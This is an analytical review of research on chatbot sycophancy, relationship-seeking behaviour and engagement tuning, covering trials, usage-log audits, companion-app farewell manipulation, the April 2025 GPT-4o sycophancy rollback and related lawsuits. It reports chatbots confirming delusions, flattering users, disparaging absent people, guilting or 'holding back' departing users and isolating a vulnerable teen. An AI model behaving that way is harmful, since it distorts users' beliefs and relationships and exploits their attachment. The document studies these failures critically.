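Brief conversations with a validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a challenging chatbot had the opposite effect. The validating chatbot also made people more likely to consider themselves better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. People still consistently preferred it and chose it when they had the option.

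In the third experiment, one-sided facts caused the changes in attitude, while validation caused the enjoyment. Tuning on enjoyment would therefore reward validation directly, and one-sided facts only to the extent that they appear in the same replies. A developer could in principle keep the validation, which people enjoy, and remove most of the one-sided facts, which harden their opinions.

Asking users to rate fairness instead of enjoyment would probably not reduce flattery. Participants saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased, so a reward model trained on such ratings would still give agreement higher scores.

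Hall and Hart found a similar preference for validation in a 2026 trial in Computers in Human Behavior, summarised in Lee's *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026). Each of 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular chatbot with its default behaviour. Those given the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those given the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more developed answers.

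The trial didn't test what participants knew afterwards, so their feeling of having learned more doesn't show that they did. The longer answers are better evidence that they thought harder, although people who have just been contradicted also have more to explain. Each person used only one chatbot, so the trial also doesn't show that people would choose the validating one after trying both.

Results for the default chatbot were close to those for the validating one on liking, enjoyment and depth of thought, so users who never ask for flattery may already be getting its effects. Hall and Hart's trial does not show how the default came to be that way. In the open models that Yang and colleagues examined, most of the flattery in advice appeared before any preference training.

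### A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot

The trials of chatbot agreement measured people after a single session, but intimacy builds over time. Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The researchers controlled the chatbot's intimacy with a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to the model's internal activity during a conversation. They trained the vector on pairs of replies so that adding it made Llama-3.1-70B more relationship-seeking and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. They made five versions of the chatbot by setting the vector's strength at different values from −1 to +1, with 0 leaving the model unmodified. Participants could not easily change a steered model's style by asking. When simulated users tried, its score on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking moved by less than a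 quarter of a point, while the scores of models given their style in a prompt moved by about four points.

The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or UK policy, and randomised whether the chatbot had memory of earlier conversations. About 90% of participants finished the month. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Both groups came from the same recruitment pool, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so comparisons between one conversation and a month of conversations are less reliable.

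The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones. All but the last two rows use scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
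| Relying on it for problems and advice | +2.7 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations (no clear difference) |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (no clear difference) |

Users rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Over time they found the relationship-seeking chatbots less engaging and the colder ones more engaging, at about the same rate. After a month they still found the relationship-seeking ones slightly more engaging, so collecting ratings then instead of on the first day would weaken the pressure towards intimacy but not reverse it.

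The result seems to conflict with the finding by Cheng and colleagues that a warm tone barely affected ratings, but the trials differed. Cheng and colleagues had participants read one reply about an imagined dispute, while Kirk and colleagues had them hold whole conversations with chatbots that told jokes, disclosed personal details and claimed to have feelings.

People liked the moderately relationship-seeking chatbot, at a strength of +0.5, more than the colder versions or the most intense one. Attachment and the wish for future companionship also peaked at that strength. Tuning on these ratings should therefore make a cold chatbot warmer but discourage the most effusive behaviour. Nobody has measured users' ratings across levels of agreement in the same way, so it is unclear whether users also start to mark flattery down beyond some point.

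Kirk and colleagues also compared products with the five versions. Across 100 models, they found a rise of 0.95 points a year on their ten-point scale. This had brought the median model released in 2025 to a steering strength of about 0.28, just over halfway from the unmodified Llama to the version people liked best. One unit of steering strength added 2.39 points on the scale, so at the same rate the median model would reach the best-liked strength in roughly seven more months. If user approval is driving the trend, it should level off around there. A continued rise well past that level would suggest another cause, or users with different tastes from those in the trial.

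### Attachment without better health

Sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster for the relationship-seeking ones. Meanwhile, people felt less understood by the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" increasing while "liking" declined, a pattern that psychologists associate with dependence.

The rise in sadness is weaker evidence than the 6-point average difference between warm and cold versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot, and the extra rise for the warmer versions was only just statistically significant. Participants were also about to lose a paid daily activity, which 93% said they had enjoyed. The average difference does not have this problem, because the study ended for all groups.

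To avoid relying only on what participants said about their feelings, the researchers let them spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the chatbot. Of those who had used it for a month, 44% did, and their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to it once. There was no clear difference in goodbyes between all the relationship-seeking versions and all the avoiding ones, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest chatbot. About 16% of those who did felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

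Kirk and colleagues found that in 23% of participants, sadness about losing the chatbot rose while liking for it fell, which they describe as signals of dependency. They estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. For people who also discuss emotional topics instead of politics, the estimate is one in 11. These figures are not diagnoses. They reflect only the direction of change on two rating scales, so they could include someone whose sadness rose slightly from a very low level.

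The researchers measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the month. They found no difference in emotional health, with a margin of error of about 0.05 standard deviations either way, so even a small average benefit or harm is unlikely. Relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points more on a 100-point scale than relationship-avoiding ones, but this benefit shrank over the month.

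People who discussed emotional topics with the chatbot ended up with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed policy. But those who had emotional conversations for a month did about as well as people who had talked to the chatbot only once, and those who discussed policy did slightly better, so the difference doesn't mean the emotional conversations did harm.

In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026), 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a chatbot designed to be consistently supportive, texting a randomly chosen first-year student, or writing a short journal entry each day. Texting the chatbot did not provide the same psychological benefits as texting the student. A pleasant, supportive chatbot can therefore still be a poor substitute for an ordinary acquaintance, at least for people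 who have just arrived somewhere new.

Flattery may explain some of the results that Kirk and colleagues attribute to intimacy. In a separate test of the steered model, sycophancy rose from 36.9% at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. Participants used a narrower range of settings, but sycophancy rose steadily across the full range. People who enjoyed the warmer chatbot may partly have enjoyed its agreement. To separate the effects of warmth and agreement, researchers would need to spend several weeks testing a warm chatbot that disagrees as often as a cold one.

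### Few trials of provocation

Randomised trials of rude or hostile chatbots are scarce. The nearest evidence comes from trials of chatbots that politely disagree with users. Hostility is a different behaviour, because a chatbot can insult a user's opponents without challenging the user.

Rathje and colleagues found that users tend to dislike disagreement, as did Hall and Hart. The University of Michigan's article in Gadget, *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026), describes another study in which people turned against chatbots that disagreed with them on social issues. Tuning a chatbot on private ratings should therefore discourage it from contradicting users, and probably from insulting them.

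The month-long trial suggests that people can get used to argument. In the policy conversations, the chatbot always argued for a proposal, whatever the participant thought of it. At first, people found these conversations less likeable and less engaging than emotional ones. Averaged over the month, though, the two were about equally engaging, and people rated the policy conversations 4.3 points more helpful. This may be partly because the topics differed and because participants who agreed with the proposal met no opposition. Still, judging by first-session ratings alone would have undervalued a chatbot that argues a case.

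No participant in these trials talked to the chatbot in front of an audience, so the results can't show whether onlookers reward a public bot for attacking someone. They also don't show whether a user would approve of an attack on an absent person. The quarrel experiments tested supportive replies that defended what the user had done, but no replies that insulted the other person.

### Is it reasonable to like validation?

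Someone who has just quarrelled with a sister may want comfort before advice, and may know things about the quarrel that a stranger on Reddit does not. It is then sensible to like a chatbot that provides comfort. Meng warns in a letter to *Science*, quoted in *CONSEQUENCES OF A.I. SYCOPHANCY* (Simanaitis, 2026), that a less sycophantic chatbot might also seem less empathetic and be harder to use.

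The trial outcomes support part of this defence. People enjoyed validation, and the relationship-seeking chatbots improved their mood for a while without measurable harm to their average health. Hall and Hart's participants may also have made a reasonable trade-off, since someone with a painful relationship problem may care more about a comforting conversation than an instructive one.

It is also debatable whether becoming less willing to apologise left people worse off. In the imagined disputes, readers had already judged the person to be in the wrong, so greater confidence was probably a mistake. In the live chats, though, Cheng and colleagues chose kinds of conflict in which reasonable people could support either side, and nobody established who was at fault. The critical chatbot told every participant that they were wrong, so it may have persuaded some to apologise who had done nothing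 wrong. The researchers also measured people's intentions and did not follow up to see whether any relationships were repaired.

The defence is weaker when people mistake validation for an impartial opinion. Rathje and colleagues found that participants considered the validating chatbot unbiased. In the live chats, similar shares of people described the chatbot as objective or fair whether it supported them (7%) or criticised them (8%). Those shares are small because they count only people who mentioned this unprompted. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, people who saw the adviser as more objective were more influenced by flattery. Users who want comfort and know they are getting it have made a choice, but a thumbs-up from someone who thinks they are getting a fair hearing is poor evidence that they wanted flattery.

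The same defence does not justify one-sided facts, because Rathje and colleagues found that people's enjoyment came from validation. A chatbot could acknowledge that a user is hurt and then explain how the other person might see the quarrel. None of these trials included a chatbot designed to do both, so it is unknown whether users would rate it as highly as one that simply takes their side.

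## Usage logs and audits of assistants and companion apps

Conversation logs show how often a chatbot behaves in a given way in ordinary use, and sometimes how its users rate it, whereas trials show what people like when researchers decide how the chatbot behaves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud (2026) examined about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

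| Kind | What a severe case looks like | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user hands moral judgement over to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user leaves decisions in many areas of life to Claude | 1 in 6,000 |

These figures measure risk, because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation. They could see that Claude had endorsed a conspiracy theory, but could seldom see what the user did as a result. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind.

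To protect users' privacy, the researchers had models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, such as routine coding help, which left about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded each one as none, mild, moderate or severe. When a person graded 50 other conversations on the same scales, Opus gave the same grade 74% of the time and was within one grade 96% of the time.

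That accuracy is good enough to compare topics. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and less than 1% of those about software. The severe rates are less certain. If Opus wrongly graded one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the severe cases of distorted belief, and a check on 50 conversations is too small to detect errors that rare. Haiku also missed some real cases, discarding about 12% of the moderate and severe ones in a separate test.

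Flattery was the most common way Claude risked distorting users' beliefs. Claude rarely made up the false belief. More often the user suspected something, such as secret surveillance, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" or "SMOKING GUN". Most of these users asked for validation and then built on it.

Claude was also hostile towards people outside the chat. When users asked for moral verdicts, it called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". In one group of severe cases, it praised plans for confronting relatives, neighbours or business opponents, using phrases such as "kill shot". These phrases come from summaries written by a model, so they are illustrative rather than exact quotations. They still show that a private chatbot can attack an absent person to please the user, a kind of reply the randomised trials did not test.

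### How users rated these conversations

Anthropic keeps user-rated conversations longer than others, so the researchers also graded about 560,000 of them from October 2024 to November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of the whole set. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Flagged conversations became more common as the monthly thumbs-up rate rose from about 73% in late 2024 to almost 84% in October 2025, so more of them came from months when users rated everything highly. This could account for up to about four percentage points of the difference, since no month's overall rate was above 83.7%. Even if no difference remained, users would not be rating these conversations lower than others, so a reward model trained on their clicks would not learn to avoid them.

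A thumbs-up also doesn't prove that the user liked the flattery. The rating applied to the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a franker reply.

Anthropic's summary of the study reports that the pattern reversed when users appeared to have acted on what Claude gave them, and ratings of these conversations were below average. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, and then regretted it. Similarly, buyers in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues gave lower ratings once they knew whether the product suited them. But the low ratings in these conversations with Claude are partly due to how the researchers identified them. One sign they looked for was regret, such as "I should have listened to my intuition", and users who express regret are unlikely to click thumbs-up.

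Users who had adopted a false belief and acted on it rated their conversations above average, presumably because most of them still held the belief. Asking for ratings later would not help much with users like these.

### A preference model that did not penalise such replies

The researchers then tested a preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) that the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude Opus wrote 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering answer, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers used the preference model to choose among them by best-of-N sampling.

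The share of disempowering replies hardly changed as N increased, so the preference model neither favoured nor penalised such replies much on these prompts. Selecting harder on raw thumbs-up clicks might have made them more common. Selecting on this model didn't, but it didn't make them rarer either, even though the training was supposed to reward honesty. The prompts were artificial, so the test doesn't show how the model scores replies in ordinary conversations.

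Some of the replies classed as disempowering also look harmless. In one example, an overwhelmed user who has not eaten by early afternoon asks Claude to "just decide for me". In one reply, which scored 0.84, the user is told to stop work and eat. Another, which scored −0.14, gives much the same advice but adds that the user knows their own situation best. The grader classed only the first as disempowering. Many people would consider that reply the better one, so a preference model that penalised every reply of this kind would make Claude less useful. The researchers also found that the grader sometimes classed replies differently when there was no apparent difference between them.

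### Why the rise in 2025 has no settled cause

Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations over the fourteen months, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The rate climbed over several months rather than jumping as soon as the models came out, which suggests that they were not the whole explanation.

Users also rated more conversations about personal topics as the year went on. This explains only part of the rise, because the rate also increased within the riskiest topics. Users disclosed more distress too. They may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. Claude may also have made fewer basic errors, giving users less reason to rate ordinary work and making personal conversations a larger share of the ratings.

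Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, so growing flattery is not an obvious explanation. The researchers found that a larger share of rated conversations was disempowering in months when more of them were about mental health, with a correlation of 0.92. That is weak evidence that users seek out disempowering replies, because any two quantities that rise steadily over fourteen months will be strongly correlated. Anthropic could test whether Claude itself had changed by giving older and newer models the same conversations and grading their replies.

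### How companion apps answer a goodbye

A companion app can learn from whether its users stay, as well as from ratings like those Claude's users can give. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined the moment when a user tries to leave. They first checked how often people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of chat logs, 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to have one.

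De Freitas and colleagues then tested six popular companion apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the bot, and send a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." They did this 200 times for each app, using a new account or a fresh conversation each time, and classified the bot's replies to the farewell by hand.

| App | Manipulative answers |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
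| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation. Including it lowers the figure to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"). Bots also pleaded not to be abandoned, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back.

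The bots did this after only four exchanges, so a long conversation wasn't the cause. But the audit can't show whether training, a persona prompt or a script was responsible. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters at random. If a character's creator describes him as a jealous boyfriend, he may well grab the user's wrist, whatever signals the company trained on.

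Chai's low figure is hard to explain if training for longer conversations makes chatbots manipulative. Chai has published its method of rewarding replies that keep users talking, yet its bots were the least manipulative of the five. But the other companies may use similar rewards without publishing them, and the researchers reached Chai's bots through a programming interface, which may not select replies in the same way as the app.

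### What makes people stay after saying goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues next tested whether these tactics work. They had 1,161 US adults talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion bot running on GPT-4, and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with one of six scripted messages, after which people could leave or carry on for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on an imaginary app and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

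| Bot's answer to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Time spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
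| Pleads not to be abandoned | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The paper's widely quoted increase of "up to 14×" refers to the number of messages, which was close to zero in the comparison group. The largest increase in time was about sixfold.

People stayed for the promise of "one more thing" mainly out of curiosity. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words in all five manipulative conditions, but not the extra time. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. These findings about motives are less certain than the finding that people stayed, because the researchers randomised the messages people received but not the emotions they felt.

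The researchers found a similar pattern when they read 250 of the conversations in which people replied to a manipulative message. About three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. When Jessie grabbed the user's arm, a third reacted negatively, with replies such as "Are you threatening me?"

This is evidence that a bot can benefit from provoking the person it is talking to, even without an audience, as Pang and colleagues suspected of BlenderBot. Anger increased the number of messages but not the time spent, so tuning a bot on message counts should encourage provocation more than tuning it on minutes.

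However, some of the effect may not come from manipulation. The neutral goodbye ended the conversation, while the other messages gave the user something to respond to. A friendly question about the user's evening plans might also have prompted a message or two, but the researchers did not test one.

The tactics don't seem to depend on an established bond. In a third experiment, the promise of "one more thing" worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a fifteen-minute one. A bond could still strengthen other tactics. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) proposes that a bot's distress makes users want to look after it, and predicts that attached users will find it harder to leave. Pleading was the least effective tactic with people who had just met Jessie, but nobody has tested it in the same way on people who have used a companion for months.

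Tuning on return visits should discourage the harsher tactics, because people said they would be more likely to abandon an app that used them. It would probably not discourage the promise of "one more thing", which kept people longest without making them more inclined to quit. These ratings come from a single exchange on an imaginary app, so people might react differently if their own companion did this every night.

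### Romance, follow-up questions and long conversations

A bot can also prolong a conversation well before the user says goodbye. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* described companions that ended every turn with a question. One companion told a student leaving for school to enjoy the day and said it wanted to hear that night how everything had gone. This message gives the user a reason to come back, but the farewell audit might well have counted it as a normal goodbye.

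Some ChatGPT users have noticed a similar habit. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit posts and comments from the second half of 2025, in which some users took closing offers such as "Would you like me to..." as an attempt to keep them engaged. Tuning on heart reactions is an unlikely cause of this habit, because it made Meta's chatbots ask fewer follow-up questions. The posts come from people who chose to discuss the subject. Many complained about flattery, but people dealing with trauma, isolation or mental illness often wanted the affirmation.

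*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that the rest of a conversation was on average more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its sentience also predicted longer conversations.

People who are already absorbed in a chatbot may be more likely to become romantic with it, so these correlations don't show that romance keeps people talking. But a reward model trained on continuation learns whatever predicts another message, whether or not it causes one. It could therefore score romantic replies highly just because they tend to occur in long conversations, and tuning would then make the chatbot more romantic with everyone. The study concerns people who had delusional conversations, so the link may be weaker among ordinary users.

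### A small group of heavy users

Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that emotional use of ChatGPT is concentrated in a small group of users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to search over 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as users seeking support or expressing affection, and ChatGPT calling them by pet names. The study focused on people who used ChatGPT's voice mode and compared the heaviest users with a random sample.

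Even among about 6,000 heavy users, most showed any given cue in few or none of their conversations. The top tenth showed cues regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. The heavy users as a group triggered some classifiers, such as the one for pet names, more than twice as often as the random sample did.

This concentration could distort tuning on behavioural signals. Someone who chats for hours every day produces far more continuation labels than someone who asks one question a week. Unless the developer limits how much each person contributes, the reward model will learn mainly from the heaviest users.

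Over three months, most of these users changed little, while small groups showed more or fewer emotional cues. Phang and colleagues could not tell from the logs whether ChatGPT or events in the users' lives had caused the changes. They also received 4,076 survey responses, but could compare answers with conversations for only about 400 people. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more emotional conversations with it. People chose whether to answer, so respondents may not be typical users.

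The researchers also ran a 28-day trial, which 981 of 2,539 recruits completed. They randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT by text or with one of two voices, and used a system prompt to make one voice engaging and the other emotionally distant. The engaging voice produced more emotional cues than the distant one, but users did not clearly show more emotion in return. The text version produced more cues than either voice, so a chatbot can seem emotional without a prompt that asks for it.

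People who used ChatGPT longest during the trial were lonelier at the end, socialised less and showed more signs of dependence. But the researchers did not control how long people used it, and those who had less social contact at the start tended to use it slightly more. On average, participants became less lonely but socialised less. The trial had no group that used no chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. The four-week relationship trial, which varied the chatbot's manner directly, found no clear effect on average emotional health.

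### Causes that logs and audits miss

Outside researchers often can't see the instructions behind a companion's behaviour. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) audited how companions respond to vulnerable users, starting with 553 transcripts donated by Replika and Character.AI users and keeping 145 after removing short conversations and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. The transcripts did not record how users had configured their companions, so the audit could not separate the effects of Character.AI's model from those of the personas its users had written. Users also chose which conversations to donate, and may have held back the most embarrassing or disturbing ones.

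An app's design can matter too. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) examined the interfaces of five popular companion apps and found many manipulative design features, along with game-like elements and erotic content. Such features could bring users back even if the bot's replies were unremarkable. A reward model whose only input is the conversation would then wrongly attribute those visits to the replies.

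## Case reports of flattery in chat assistants

Outside audits can show how a chatbot behaves, but seldom why. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT much more flattering. It then published two accounts within a week, explaining what it had changed in training and why it had gone ahead with the release. Reporters later interviewed many of its employees.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

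GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI improved it by testing many small training changes separately, then combining them into one new version. The April update changed how the model used feedback and memory and gave it fresher data, among other things. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (New York Times, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions of a new ChatGPT model and kept a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these with some of its users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI confirms that the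 test users seemed to like the new model, but it has not published the size of the effect.

OpenAI writes that some of its expert testers, who tried the model by hand, found its behaviour slightly "off" and that some worried about its tone, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. Three employees told the reporters, however, that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel before the launch to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. A member of the team said that HH was too eager to validate users and to keep the conversation going.

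OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's other tests of behaviour generally looked good. The testers' impressions conflicted with the users' approval, and OpenAI launched the model because users had liked it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours.

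OpenAI lists harms beyond empty compliments: validating doubts, "fueling anger", urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. It gives no examples or counts, so it is unclear how often these occurred.

Test users liked the model, but the public mocked it within two days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, OpenAI blamed its reliance on short-term feedback and admitted that it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Users may enjoy compliments at first and tire of them within days. The people who complained may also have been unusual, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's most vocal users, and quieter users may have continued to enjoy the praise.

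### Did the thumbs-up reward cause the flattery?

OpenAI knows what it changed, what its tests showed and why it launched the model, but it is less sure what caused the flattery. In its first account, it blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. In its second, on 2 May, it gave an "early assessment" that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have contributed when combined. It believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and that user feedback had probably made the shift larger. It had also seen memory worsen flattery in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

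Reward signals that are harmless separately can favor flattery when combined. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main reward scores a plain reply 0.5 points above a flattering one, and each of two new signals scores the flattering reply 1 point higher. If only one new signal is added, with 20% of the total weight, the plain reply still wins by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points, so a developer testing each signal separately would see no problem. If both are added at 20% each, the flattering reply wins by 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1 points.

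OpenAI has not published its real weights, and the example may not fit the other changes. Memory, for instance, can give the model more to flatter the user about, even if the rewards stay the same.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite. They write that OpenAI's teams examined the components of HH and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This supports the first account, but the finding comes from the same company, and the article does not describe the evidence. To confirm the finding, OpenAI would need to train the update again without the thumbs signal and grade both versions on the same prompts. It may already have suitable models, since it tests changes separately before combining them.

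Meta's heart experiment did isolate the effect of its reward but did not measure flattery, so neither case directly shows that training on users' clicks increased flattery.

The evidence is stronger for the other kind of approval tuning, in which a company uses approval to choose between versions of a model. Even if the thumbs signal had no effect on training, OpenAI chose HH partly because users liked it, and overrode its own testers to release it. The A/B test could not have created HH's flattery, but it gave OpenAI a reason to release a flattering model to hundreds of millions of people.

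### The earlier version was flattering too

OpenAI went back to a late-March version known internally as GG. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not return to an older model because doing so would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding.

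The rollback therefore removed only the most recent increase in flattery. OpenAI's leaders had already received a wave of strange emails in March from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. The reward signal OpenAI added in April can't explain those emails.

Approval may still have played a part in the earlier flattery. In its first account, OpenAI describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a normal part of how it taught its models, while in its second it describes the April signal as "additional". The company has not explained how much the March version depended on user feedback, or how that feedback shaped it. Without that information, comparing GG with HH could show the combined effect of the April changes but not the total effect of approval tuning.

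### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back more against delusions. Some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. Paying customers protested, and the company reversed the withdrawal within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their creative work to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. Their feedback shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and OpenAI added settings for warmth and enthusiasm to ChatGPT. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day.

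That figure probably understates how many people liked the old model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that OpenAI had brought it back for paying subscribers, so people on the free plan could not choose it. Others may have switched because the newer models were more capable, or because OpenAI had made them warmer.

The protest also shows that user approval can shape a chatbot without any training on users' clicks. Subscribers complained that a model was too cold, and OpenAI made the next ones warmer. The company intended the added warmth, so it is not drift. Any extra agreement that came with it might be drift, since OpenAI's published aims discourage flattery.

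In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees who described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Such a target gives staff a reason to favour versions that bring people back, as HH had done in its A/B test, though it does not require flattery.

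### Lawsuits over validating chatbots

By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025, had sued in August. ChatGPT sometimes suggested that he call a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. Florida's complaint against OpenAI quotes a message ChatGPT sent him: "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." This is closer to intimacy than to flattery, because the chatbot was offering itself in place of his family.

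Raine began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025, so the April update cannot have started those conversations. His case may still involve flattery by earlier versions. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations, which is a separate problem from flattery.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't show how common such crises are, and some of these people might have fallen ill anyway. OpenAI later estimated, from a sample taken after GPT-5 came out, that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Without a similar figure for GPT-4o, nobody can tell whether the change of model helped.

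On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI designed sycophancy as a feature to draw people into longer conversations, which supply training data and sell subscriptions. In one of its examples, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. It told him he needed a paid plan to develop the theory, and he bought one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the chat logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

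Those rates are striking, but they come from a conversation that attracted attention because it went so badly. Florida also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That analysis covers far more people but is weaker evidence of flattery, because "yes" is often the right answer.

The most serious example of agreement in the complaint concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who suspected his mother of poisoning him. Florida alleges that ChatGPT assured him he wasn't crazy. When his mother was annoyed that he had switched off a printer, it described her reaction as fitting "someone protecting a surveillance asset". Such a reply flatters the user's suspicions and turns him against someone outside the conversation. Soelberg later killed his mother and himself. Mental illness might have led to the killing even without ChatGPT,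 and the complaint cannot show how much ChatGPT's replies contributed.

Many of Florida's other allegations do not involve flattery, including those about wrong medical advice, information about weapons and weak age checks. In one case, ChatGPT allegedly called a suicidal man "a pathetic excuse for a human being". This reply is hard to explain as a simple attempt to please him, though it is unclear from the complaint whether he had asked for insults.

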